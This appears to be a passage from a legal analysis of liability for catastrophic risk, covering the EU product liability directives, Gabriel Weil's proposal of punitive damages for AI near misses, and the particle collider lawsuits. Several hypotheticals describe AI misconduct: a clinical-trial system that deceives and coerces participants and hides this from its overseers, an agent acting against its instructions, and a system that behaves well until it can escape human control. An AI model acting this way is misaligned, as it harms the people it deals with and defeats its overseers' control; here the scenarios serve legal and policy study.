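| HIV in blood, Netherlands (1999) | Blood can carry HIV despite screening | The virus in one new donor's blood | Yes |
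| Oysters, Australia (2000) | Oysters can carry hepatitis A | The virus in the oysters sold | Yes |
| Hepatitis C in blood, England (2001) | Some donated blood carries the virus | The virus in one bag | No |

A Dutch patient caught HIV from donated blood during heart surgery. The donor had probably contracted the virus too recently for the existing test to detect it. An Amsterdam court agreed with the patient that the blood was defective, because the public did not know about the risk of infection, which the supplier put at one in a million, and was entitled to expect no risk. The patient still lost because it was not practically possible to screen donations with a new test that might have found the virus.

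*Rb. Amsterdam 3 February 1999, NJ 1999, 621 (HIV-contaminated blood)*, a case note from BIICL, a British institute of comparative law, criticises the court for asking whether the supplier could have avoided the risk, when it should have asked only whether the risk was known. The criticism seems right, because under the Dutch court's reasoning a company could keep selling goods it knew would injure somebody as long as nobody had found a way to identify the dangerous ones. Burton also noticed that the court had referred to what could be "expected" of the supplier, although expectations belong to the definition of a defect, an issue the court had already decided in the patient's favour.

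Still, the Dutch reading was possible. The directive referred to discovering "the existence of the defect", and Burton admitted that those words could mean a defect in blood generally or in one bag. He chose the general meaning because of the directive's purpose. The result depended on how broadly the judge described the defect, just as in negligence it depends on how broadly the judge describes the kind of harm that must be foreseeable.

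*Hepatitis and Development Risks* (Salvador Coderch, Seuba and colleagues, 2000) reported that Spain's Supreme Court had ordered a laboratory to pay €300,506 to a patient infected with hepatitis C by blood it sold in 1986, two years before anyone identified the virus.

### One scientist's warning

If producers are no longer excused once a danger is known, courts must decide how many people have to know about it. The European Court of Justice addressed this question in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), after the European Commission complained about the British act. The act excused a producer if makers of similar products could not "be expected to have discovered the defect", which the Commission thought came close to a negligence test.

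The court dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British judges would misapply the directive. But it set a demanding test for the defence. The producer must prove that no scientific knowledge accessible when the product went into circulation, however advanced and in whatever field, would have revealed the defect. The producer's own knowledge and the normal practice of its industry are irrelevant.

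Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the court, went further. He thought that if a single scientist had warned that a product might be dangerous, and everyone else disagreed, the manufacturer was "no longer faced with an unforeseeable risk". Today's isolated opinion might become tomorrow's consensus. His one concession concerned research that had no realistic chance of reaching a European producer, such as a paper in a Chinese journal that never circulated outside Manchuria. The court did not expressly adopt the point about isolated opinions, but Burton and both sides in the blood case treated it as the law. (A German court later gave isolated warnings much less weight, in a case about a particle collider.)

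Tesauro's rule sets a far lower threshold than the "real risk" that a claimant must show in negligence, and the producer bears the burden of proof. Warnings that AI systems could escape human control are numerous and easy to find. A developer could answer that a general warning is conjecture and would not have enabled anyone to discover the flaw in its particular model. The blood authority made a similar argument and lost, but by then nobody doubted that some blood carried the virus. A judge who thought that loss of control was purely theoretical could decide that no "knowledge" of it existed yet.

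The Manchuria exception may also matter for AI, because developers hold much of the best evidence about how their own models fail. Burton suggested that the exception might cover unpublished research kept inside a company's laboratory. On this view, a warning that one developer kept private would not count against its competitors.

### American strict liability

American judges have ruled both ways on the same issue. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Illinois held a hospital strictly liable for hepatitis in transfused blood, although the hospital said it had no way to detect the virus. Almost every state now has a law protecting blood suppliers from such claims.

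*Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982) is the strongest American decision for victims of unknowable dangers. Asbestos manufacturers argued that they could not have warned workers about a danger nobody knew of at the time. The Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to allow this defence. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that trials about what scientists could have known decades earlier would confuse juries. It also said that what is knowable depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so companies should pay when they fail to discover a danger.

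Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances. The plaintiff's teeth had turned grey after she took an antibiotic as a child. The court held that a manufacturer must warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, but it required the manufacturer to prove that the information was not reasonably available, much as the European defence does.

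Elsewhere, foreseeability has become part of the definition of a defect. Korzec identifies two main American tests for defects, one based on a product's risks and utility and the other on what consumers expect. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law favours the first. It treats a design as defective when a reasonable alternative would have reduced the "foreseeable risks of harm", so a claimant who could not have won a negligence claim may not win under this test either.

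A claimant could avoid the question of defects by arguing that the developer's whole activity was abnormally dangerous. Blasting is the classic example of such an activity, and people who carry one on are liable for the resulting physical harm however careful they were. But the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts requires that the activity create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be "one of common usage".

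This test also depends on how likely the harm is. A claimant who cannot prove negligence because experts' estimates differ too widely must still persuade a judge that the same risk is "highly significant". The severity of the possible harm helps the claimant, because the Institute's commentary lets judges consider it along with likelihood. Any evidence that careful developers cannot reliably control their systems also helps. Common usage could be another obstacle, because a judge could define the relevant activity as either training the most capable models, which few companies do, or using them, which a great many businesses do.

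### Software under the new directive

The European Union has replaced the 1985 directive with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which expressly includes software among products. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), the new directive's preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

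Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left a product launched on that day outside both this directive and the one it replaces. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed this to "after 8 December". The deadline for national laws is still 9 December 2026. In a country that misses it, an injured person cannot enforce the directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

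The new directive helps claimants considerably. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a judge must presume them once the claimant shows that they are likely, and the developer then has to disprove them. The new directive also removes countries' option to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items. The old directive allowed such a cap if it was at least 70 million ECU (the euro's predecessor).

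The new directive keeps the development risk defence but narrows it. Under the old directive, only the state of knowledge when the product went into circulation counted. Now, knowledge that emerges while the product remains under the manufacturer's control also counts, and a manufacturer that can supply software updates keeps control. An AI developer therefore probably cannot use the defence for a problem that was unknown at launch but discovered a year later, while the developer could still send out a fix.

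In the limited case of the AI agent that acts against its instructions, the companies that lose records and payments would get nothing under the directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes damage to property or data used exclusively for business. But their losses would have made the danger public. If people died a year later because the agent still had the same flaw, the developer would struggle to call it undiscoverable, so bereaved families could claim for the catastrophic case partly because of the earlier failures.

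The developer might argue instead that the agent was not defective. Burton found the blood case fairly easy because he could compare an infected bag with the clean ones. Every copy of an AI model has the same flaw, so a court would have no sound copy to use for comparison. Burton also said that a danger may not count as a defect if the public fully knows about it and accepts it, as with alcohol. Publicity about loss of control therefore slightly strengthens the argument that the agent was not defective, although it weakens the development risk defence. Even so, a court would be very unlikely to find that the public had accepted a danger of mass death.

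Governments can exclude the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the old directive, and *Comparison of Civil Liability for Defective Products* notes that Germany has a separate strict regime for licensed medicines without it. Countries may keep such rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new rules for specific categories of products, if the rules are proportionate and serve the public interest. A country could therefore make developers of the most capable AI models liable even for undiscoverable defects, but it would have to justify this to the Commission and normally wait up to six months for an opinion.

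### Who should bear the unknown

The European Commission's first proposal for the 1985 directive made producers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered. The European Economic and Social Committee objected in 1979 that insurance against unforeseeable risks would be expensive and would inhibit innovation. The Commission replied that excluding those risks would make consumers bear them. The directive's defence for such defects was a concession to producers. A later study for the Commission judged the defence well founded, concluding that it leaves companies more money for research and probably helps to keep insurance costs stable and litigation at a reasonable level.

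Stolker (1990), in *Objections to the Development Risk Defence*, thought that the defence did not belong in strict liability and that producers were better placed than victims to absorb the risk. The findings on insurance do not really refute this, since premiums may stay low because injured people and public health services are paying for the losses instead.

*Beshada* suggests a better objection: the defence rewards developers for staying ignorant of risks. A developer that publishes alarming test results may deprive itself and its competitors of the defence, and it can avoid that risk by not running the tests. Without the defence, a developer would pay for the harm regardless of what anyone knew, so it would have more reason to look for dangers early. The concern that this would discourage innovation is legitimate for a new medicine that might injure a few patients and save thousands,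 but it is less persuasive when the innovation could kill people who never bought or used it.

Abolishing the defence would help victims of a catastrophe less than victims of infected blood, because a company can pay only what it has. A developer worth $100 billion that caused a $10 trillion loss could cover only 1% of it, even if the law held it liable for unknown dangers.

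## Punitive damages for near misses: a proposal to price uninsurable AI risk

If lawsuits over one million deaths would bankrupt a company, it has no additional financial reason to avoid causing ten million. After human extinction, nobody could sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts make developers pay before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, its developer would pay for both the harm and the risk of catastrophe. Weil calls such an event a near miss or a warning shot.

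Most damages are meant to compensate victims for their losses. American courts can add punitive damages, usually to punish outrageous behaviour. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would instead use them to make developers expect to pay, on average, for all the harm they risk, including harm so large that no court could make them pay for it afterwards.

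In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil imagines a developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a system that also has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The developer's expected gain is $50 billion. Daniel Filan, the host, mentions that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, 8 billion deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of them is an expected loss of $80 billion. The expected loss to the world exceeds the developer's expected gain, but the developer still has a strong incentive to release the system because it can lose only what it owns.

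Weil believes the largest insurance policies cover around $10 billion, enough for about 1,000 deaths at Filan's figure. In his article, he assumed a limit of $1 trillion. In the interview, he suggests that courts start with a low limit and let developers prove that they can insure more. A developer that proved it could buy $100 billion of cover would then owe punitive damages only for the risk of harms above that amount.

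### Dividing the bill

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces others into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug makes these participants ill, and they sue. Nobody wanted the system to behave this way, and its developer could not have been confident that a failure would do so little harm.

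Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, illustrates the case with numbers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages total $10 million. The court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, so the expected loss was $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

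Some small harms reveal more about the large danger than others. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive award, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

*N* is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate. *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. *EP* is an elasticity, which measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when the developer takes precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury. The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. *EA* is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

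Suppose the system does $5 million of harm by deceiving participants and another $5 million through ordinary billing errors. Precautions against deception have an elasticity of 1 and those against billing errors 0.2, so the average is 0.6. If *N* is $2 billion, the deceived participants together get about $1.67 billion and the overcharged customers about $333 million. The developer therefore has five times as much incentive to prevent the deception.

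The elasticities only determine how the total is divided among the harms, because the formula compares each harm's elasticity with the average. If every harm the system caused had an elasticity of 0.2, each ratio would be 1 and the developer would still owe the full $2 billion. Weil seems to address this with a separate condition. In the discussion under his summary of the article, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he writes that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large risk.

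Another complication is that a $2 billion award makes the developer face the whole risk only if a near miss was certain to happen. If the developer had expected a 1 in 10 chance of one, its expected cost beforehand would have been $200 million, so the award would need to be $20 billion. The formula allows for this if *CT* is the harm expected beforehand. But Weil also says that estimating *CT* amounts to working out how much harm the system actually did, and using that figure would make the award too small.

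### The award still depends on the missing probability

A one-in-a-million chance of extinction carries an expected loss of $80 billion. If the developer could expect 40 equally serious near misses, each judgment would include $2 billion in punitive damages. If the probability of extinction were a hundred times lower or higher, the award would be too.

| Probability of extinction | Expected loss | Punitive damages per near miss |
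|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | $20 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | $200 billion |

A leading developer could treat $20 million as a routine expense. An award of $200 billion would bankrupt most companies, so the court would be back to ordering a payment that nobody could collect. (Forty near misses is also a generous number, because Weil expects a developer to withdraw a system once it has revealed its misalignment. With fewer near misses, each award would have to be larger.)

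Weil suggests that specialists estimate *N* by testing the system. For each route to catastrophe, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of following it and the chance that it would do so if it could. If those were 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, that route would contribute 1 in a million. Adding up the probabilities for each route gives a minimum, since nobody can list every route. Evaluators can measure capabilities reasonably well, but they can't safely stage the situations that would show whether a system would follow a route it was capable of following.

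A bad guess at the unknown probability of catastrophe does matter less under Weil's proposal than under Learned Hand's formula for negligence. Weil's rule uses the probability to set how much the developer pays, whereas Hand's formula uses it to decide whether the developer is liable at all. A jury that guessed badly under Weil's rule would still make the developer pay something for the risk, however unreliable the amount, while the same guess under Hand's formula might mean the developer paid nothing.

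### What American law would have to change

The participants in the clinical trial would first have to establish that the developer was liable. Negligence requires them to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injuries. This is hard when nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe, and Weil says that not building the system does not count as a precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares this to the case of a driver who hits a pedestrian with an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have done.

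Weil would avoid this problem through strict liability. He wants judges or legislators to treat the training and release of advanced AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. He thinks judges could do this without a radical break from existing law, but he does not expect them to. He also wants judges to take a broad view of foreseeability when they decide proximate cause.

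Punitive damages are a bigger problem. They normally require malice or recklessness, so they are unavailable in an ordinary negligence claim, let alone one based on strict liability. Weil argues that this requirement makes little sense if punitive damages exist to add deterrence where compensation provides too little. He cites the law-and-economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell, who argued decades ago that damages should rise when wrongdoers often escape liability. Under their rule, if only one victim in ten sues, that victim should collect ten times the loss. Courts did not adopt it. Many lawyers think punitive damages express society's disapproval, and on that view it is strange to punish a developer who took every reasonable care. Weil concedes that judges could not make an exception for AI alone, so they would have to change the rule for everyone.

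The US Supreme Court has added constitutional limits. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), it struck down a $2 million punitive award to a man who lost $4,000 because his new car had been secretly repainted. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. In Weil's clinical trial, punitive damages would be 200 times the compensatory damages. If they were limited to nine times, the hundred participants would collect $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of the $2 billion risk.

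Weil's proposal has some support in *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's dishonest scheme would have cost the victim far more if it had succeeded. But TXO had acted in bad faith. And in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. An award based on a risk to 8 billion such people seems open to the same objection.

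Weil therefore puts more hope in legislation. A state could abolish the malice requirement by statute, which would warn developers in advance and might satisfy part of the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice. It is less clear that a warning would resolve the problem of the ratio between punitive and compensatory damages, or the one raised by *Philip Morris*. Legislators could also send part of each award to an AI safety fund, so that someone with a $100,000 injury would not necessarily keep $20 million.

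### Compulsory insurance

Liability cannot deter a developer who does not believe in the danger. Filan raised this problem in the interview, and Weil gave Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as an example of a sceptic. Weil would require insurance coverage that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the system could do, and the developer could release it only after persuading an insurer to write an affordable policy, or investors to put up enough capital instead. The developer would therefore start paying for the risk at release, at a price set by someone whose job requires caution.

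This seems a good answer for harms that an insurer could pay for. For extinction, the insurer is in much the same position as the developer, because it would never have to pay the claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that precautions against insurable catastrophes should also reduce existential risk, to the extent that the two are correlated. Punitive awards would give the insurer more reason to guard against existential risk, but only if its policy covered them. Several states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages, so a statute would have to change that too.

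Weil rejects the American nuclear liability model for AI. Under that model, the law caps the operator's liability and the state in effect carries the largest risks. He argues that such a cap makes sense only if liability exists mainly to compensate victims rather than to prevent catastrophes. He adds that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would do the same for advanced AI.

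### Developers might remove only the warnings

A developer who expects to pay damages for near misses has a strong reason to prevent them, but preventing them may be easier than making the system safe. The developer could train the clinical-trial system never to deceive patients without removing its underlying tendency to deceive people when that serves its goals. The developer would then face fewer lawsuits, but others would no longer learn about that tendency from near misses.

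Weil accepts that this could happen. He replies that the formula should put heavy weight on elasticity, and that cutting the number of small harms does not cut the total bill unless the catastrophic risk also falls. If a developer reduces its expected near misses from 40 to 4 while *N* stays at $80 billion, each award rises from $2 billion to $20 billion. The expected total stays the same, but $20 billion is more than Weil estimates insurers will cover. A developer that eliminates near misses altogether pays nothing, as Weil acknowledges, so the incentive to hide the danger is greatest for a developer that can hide it completely.

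Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objects that liability also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their systems. As with the development risk defence, a developer could protect itself by not running tests. Weil's rule counts what the developer should have known as well as what it knew, so ignorance would not be a complete excuse, but a jury can hardly work out what a test would have shown if nobody ran it. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts must be able to check developers' work before anything goes wrong.

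### Catastrophe without a near miss

The proposal also does not work if the first serious failure is the catastrophe. A system capable enough to understand its situation might behave well until it could escape human control for good. Weil replies that the near misses do not have to happen, because developers will take care as long as they expect to be sued. A system might also be caught in a failed attempt to escape, or be so narrowly focused on one goal that it does not try to avoid being caught. Even if one system would give no warning, a slightly different version might.

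Weil acknowledges that punitive damages can cover harms only up to the insurable maximum multiplied by the number of near misses for each catastrophe. With a $10 billion maximum, 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would cover harms of up to $10 trillion, but 10 would cover only $100 billion. Extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, would need 8 million. For a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, that means 8 expected near misses. For a system with a 1-in-10,000 chance, it means 800, and no company would survive 800 such lawsuits. The method therefore works best for fairly unlikely catastrophes and breaks down as they become more likely. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release, as for new medicines.

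### Can a jury estimate the risk?

Weil thinks errors in juries' estimates of the risk matter little in individual cases, as long as they are not biased in one direction. Juries already put figures on pain and suffering after hearing from rival experts. He adds that regulators also have to estimate the risk to decide how strict to be, and must do so before the system has failed.

The comparison with pain and suffering is weaker than it looks. Jurors have all felt pain, and judges can compare an award with thousands of earlier ones, but nobody has a record of extinctions to use in checking whether juries are biased. Weil says that a jury should choose within the range of estimates a reasonable person could have reached. If that range runs from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000, awards of $20 million and $200 billion are both acceptable.

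Weil's claim that juries will know more than regulators also needs qualification. *N* is the risk as it appeared when the developer released the system, so he tells evaluators not to raise their estimates merely because harm later occurred. The failure can still show what the developer should have noticed beforehand.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a way to limit this discretion. Under his "foom liability" scheme, a court would count how many danger signs from a fixed list the AI system had shown, and punitive damages would rise with the count. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and doubts that the items are yes-or-no questions, but says a legislature could enact a better one if someone devised it. A fixed formula would make awards more predictable, but the numbers the legislature chose would still imply an estimate of the missing probability.

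### Bills that adopt only strict liability

In February 2026, Weil was still presenting the full package of strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages, in a talk advertised by Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Legislators have shown interest in strict liability. Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) would have made developers of very large models strictly liable for injuries to people other than users, if the model did something that would be a tort or crime if a human did it. Weil endorsed the bill in a legislative press release, but the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) objected that developers have little control over how other companies use their models. The Senate version died in June 2025, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025).

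The following February, representatives introduced a new version, Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), which drops the size limit and also covers injuries to users. Neither House bill provides for punitive damages, so the participants in Weil's clinical trial could recover their $10 million but none of the $2 billion.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model state bill that the advocacy group published in July, would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable only for harm that reaches 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. The clinical trial would not qualify. A developer could probably pay damages for 100 deaths, but the bill includes no way to charge it in advance for a million deaths.

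No bill containing Weil's punitive damages appears to have been introduced by late 2026, and he never expected courts to adopt them on their own. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois proposal that would instead protect developers from lawsuits over harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, provided they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

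## The particle colliders: courts asked to stop an experiment that might destroy the Earth

People who feared that a particle collider would destroy the Earth had to ask judges to stop it in advance, unlike the people who sued over the harbour fire and the infected blood, who wanted money for harm that had already happened. Physicists overwhelmingly reject the fear. The lawsuits are still instructive because one court, faced with an alleged harm this large, explained in detail how good a warning must be before a state has to act on it.

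A collider accelerates subatomic particles and smashes them together so that physicists can study the results. The dispute began over a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, then moved to the more powerful Large Hadron Collider. CERN, an intergovernmental physics organisation, operates that machine in a 27-kilometre tunnel under the Swiss-French border.

### How the safety argument changed

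Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* traces the public worry to a 1999 letter in *Scientific American*. Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, was concerned that the Brookhaven collider might create a black hole. Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize in physics, replied that this was not credible, but that a collider might conceivably make strangelets, lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. In the worst case, a strangelet would convert everything around it until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across. Wilczek thought that disaster implausible too, but journalists took an interest.

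Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the dangers. They found that the collider fell so far short of making a black hole that there was no point in refining their rough calculation. They wrote that a machine powerful enough to be even remotely dangerous was "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

Their calculation assumed that space has only three dimensions. In 2001 two teams of theorists worked out what would happen if space also has hidden dimensions. Gravity could then be much stronger at very short distances, and making a black hole would take far less energy. Steven Giddings, a member of one team, suggested that CERN's new collider might produce one every second.

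A CERN safety panel accepted in 2003 that black holes would form if these theories were right, but expected them to vanish almost at once. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that black holes lose mass by giving off radiation, and that the smallest lose it fastest. Nobody has observed this radiation, and in 2004 William Unruh, who had helped to establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes emit it "remains an open question". But Unruh later said that the collider's critics had missed the point, since physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

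In 2008 Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, published an argument meant to hold even without Hawking radiation. A microscopic black hole inside the Earth would be far smaller than an atom and pass mostly through empty space, so it would grow slowly. In a universe with seven dimensions, counting time as one, it would need at least six billion years to threaten the planet, and the Sun will probably have engulfed the Earth by then. With five dimensions the minimum was only 300,000 years, which they considered too short to settle the matter.

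Giddings and Mangano closed this gap with astronomy. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with the Earth throughout its history. The Earth's survival is not enough to rule out dangerous black holes, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep moving fast and might fly straight through the planet. One made in the collider might stay behind, because the two protons meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels out. They therefore needed objects dense enough to catch the fast black holes. They found eight white dwarfs, the compact remains of burnt-out stars, with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. If cosmic rays could make dangerous black holes, these stars would have disappeared long ago, but astronomers can still see them.

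The scientific consensus is that the collider poses no danger. A committee of the American Physical Society and Britain's Institute of Physics both endorsed CERN's 2008 safety report. The basic reason, according to a German summary of the report from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), is that everything the collider does has already happened countless times in nature.

A few scientists disagreed. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, argued that some black holes might be small enough to pass through white dwarfs too, and that under another model they might grow quickly. Within three weeks, Giddings and Mangano answered the argument about growth, but they had not answered the one about size when Johnson wrote in 2009. Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, the physicists whose model Plaga had used, published a paper with a colleague that argued against the possibility of a catastrophe.

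Johnson sees this history as a series of retreats, with CERN equally confident in each new position. One could also see it as CERN adding safety arguments. The 2001 papers undid the assurance that no collider could make a black hole, but nobody has refuted Hawking radiation, and most physicists still accept it. A dangerous black hole would now require hidden dimensions, a failure of Hawking's theory and an error in the white dwarf argument.

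Johnson's criticism of CERN's choice of words is stronger. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". On the same evidence, CERN's safety group, which relied on their paper, wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the committee that reviewed the group's work said that it excluded "any possibility" of danger.

### Suits that never reached a trial

Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the American government in Hawaii in March 2008. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the scientific dispute was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction because the government's helping to fund the collider did not bring it under the federal environmental review statute. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reports that a second ruling in 2010 went against the plaintiffs because they had shown no "credible threat of harm" and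 because the United States does not control the collider.

CERN itself was even harder to sue. A Swiss court dismissed a claim because treaties give CERN immunity from legal process in its host countries. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a temporary halt, in a short email that gave no reasons. CERN must offer arbitration or a similar process for private disputes, but it decides what form that process takes. Johnson found no sign that any objector had tried it.

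Johnson argues that an American court with jurisdiction could have stopped the experiment. In *Harris Stanley Coal & Land v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946), a railway company asked the court to stop a mine from removing underground pillars of coal, because the hillside might slide onto the track. The trial judge refused, partly because a landslide would kill people only if a train was passing. The appeals court reversed that decision and wrote that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds", a principle that would also have closed the railway if taken literally.

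Some American courts will temporarily halt an activity if the claimant raises "serious questions" and has far more to lose than the defendant. The end of the world outweighs any delay to an experiment, so a collider case would depend entirely on whether the questions were serious. Seriousness is another threshold, and a judge could not apply it by checking the physics. John Ellis, a member of CERN's safety group, suspected that even well-educated physicists from other fields might not follow Giddings and Mangano's paper.

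### The German court's test

A German woman living in Zurich avoided CERN's immunity by suing Germany, one of its member states. She wanted the government to use its position in CERN to limit the collider to energies that older machines had already reached. In the worst case, she said, the planet had less than five years left. After the lower courts refused an urgent order, she complained to Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010). It declined to take the case in an order of 18 February, 2 BvR 2502/08, but agreed that she did not have to wait for a full trial in the lower courts. The collider would reach the disputed energy before such a trial ended, and her loss of rights could not be reversed if the Earth were destroyed.

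The court's test (paragraphs 10 to 21) starts from the state's constitutional duty to protect life and health. The state does not have to exclude every conceivable risk or disprove every warning by experiment. A court will find a breach only if the authorities did nothing or took plainly inadequate measures. But officials have a heightened responsibility in unexplored areas of science, where they must gather as much information as they can.

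The larger the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If many people could suffer severe harm, an early tendency towards it is in principle enough to require action. If a scientific project could cause harm on an apocalyptic scale, current science and technology must practically rule out that outcome.

The court also explained that a possible catastrophic harm counts if people can follow how it might occur and scientists either discuss it or cannot completely rule it out. The state must then take precautions, or refrain from the activity if it is taking part itself. Hypothetical chains of cause and effect that give no ground for reasonable doubt are only residual risk. No one can ever exclude them with absolute certainty, and all citizens must bear them as part of living in a technological society.

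A complainant must first show that a danger exists, and isolated warnings are not enough. Without this requirement, the judges said, officials could not separate warnings they ought to investigate from irrelevant prophecies. The government must consider every defensible scientific finding but need not follow every opinion, and a court only reviews the government's assessment. If most scientists cannot disprove a purely theoretical possibility, that alone does not create an objective doubt.

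The complaint failed at this stage. Even the scientists who believed in the danger claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. Those models rested on many uncertain premises, which most experts rejected. The complainant had attacked a theorem that the collider's safety did not depend on, and added ideas that she said nobody had published or worked out. The court found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", according to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), a news report.

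Much of the test comes from the same court's 1978 decision on a nuclear reactor planned at Kalkar. The reactor was a fast breeder, which produces more fuel than it consumes, and the court upheld the law that allowed the authorities to license it. It reasoned that demanding absolute safety would rule out almost every use of technology, so citizens had to accept whatever uncertainty remained once a disaster was practically excluded. The collider order repeats that decision's description of scientific knowledge as only ever the latest state of possible error that nobody has yet refuted.

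The 2010 judges also explained why Kalkar did not help the complainant. In Kalkar, everyone agreed that a reactor contains deadly radioactivity, and the dispute was about whether engineers could control it. In the collider case, the dispute was about whether anything dangerous existed at all. The size of the alleged harm, "here the destruction of the Earth", did not excuse the complainant from giving a coherent account of it.

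The German test therefore requires a lower probability as the harm grows, but it still requires an equally good argument. This makes it stricter than it first appears. Experts could not "completely rule out" a collider disaster as a matter of logic, so a court that took those words literally would have had to stop the machine. The judges avoided this by letting the government decide whose doubts were reasonable.

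The test also requires a fuller account of how the harm would happen than negligence law does. The German complainant had to explain, at least in outline, how the collider would destroy the Earth, whereas the shipowners in Sydney had to show that a fire was foreseeable, but not how it would start. Advocate General Tesauro's view that one scientist's warning can make a product's danger foreseeable is almost the opposite of the German rule on isolated warnings. The difference is easier to defend than it looks, because Tesauro's rule applies after the product has hurt someone and the warning has turned out to be right, while a court that must act before any harm occurs cannot yet tell which isolated warnings are right.

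A warning about loss of control over AI would probably have a better chance in court than the warning about the collider. Researchers have published accounts of how it might happen, and too many experts take it seriously for their view to count as isolated. But a German court would probably still defer considerably to a government that had studied the evidence and judged the danger conjectural. The judges would also have to decide whether advanced AI is more like the collider or the reactor, where everyone accepts that there is a danger to control. EU law makes a similar distinction when it excludes purely hypothetical risks.

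German courts have not changed their position on the collider. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* describes a later ruling in North Rhine-Westphalia, which held that the state of scientific knowledge, given CERN's 2003 and 2008 reports, ruled out any hazard.

### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

The German judges allowed the government to rely on established science. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, pointed out a difficulty with doing so when the stakes are very high. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. To find the total probability, one must also allow for the chance that it is not:

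*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|¬*A*) × *P*(¬*A*)

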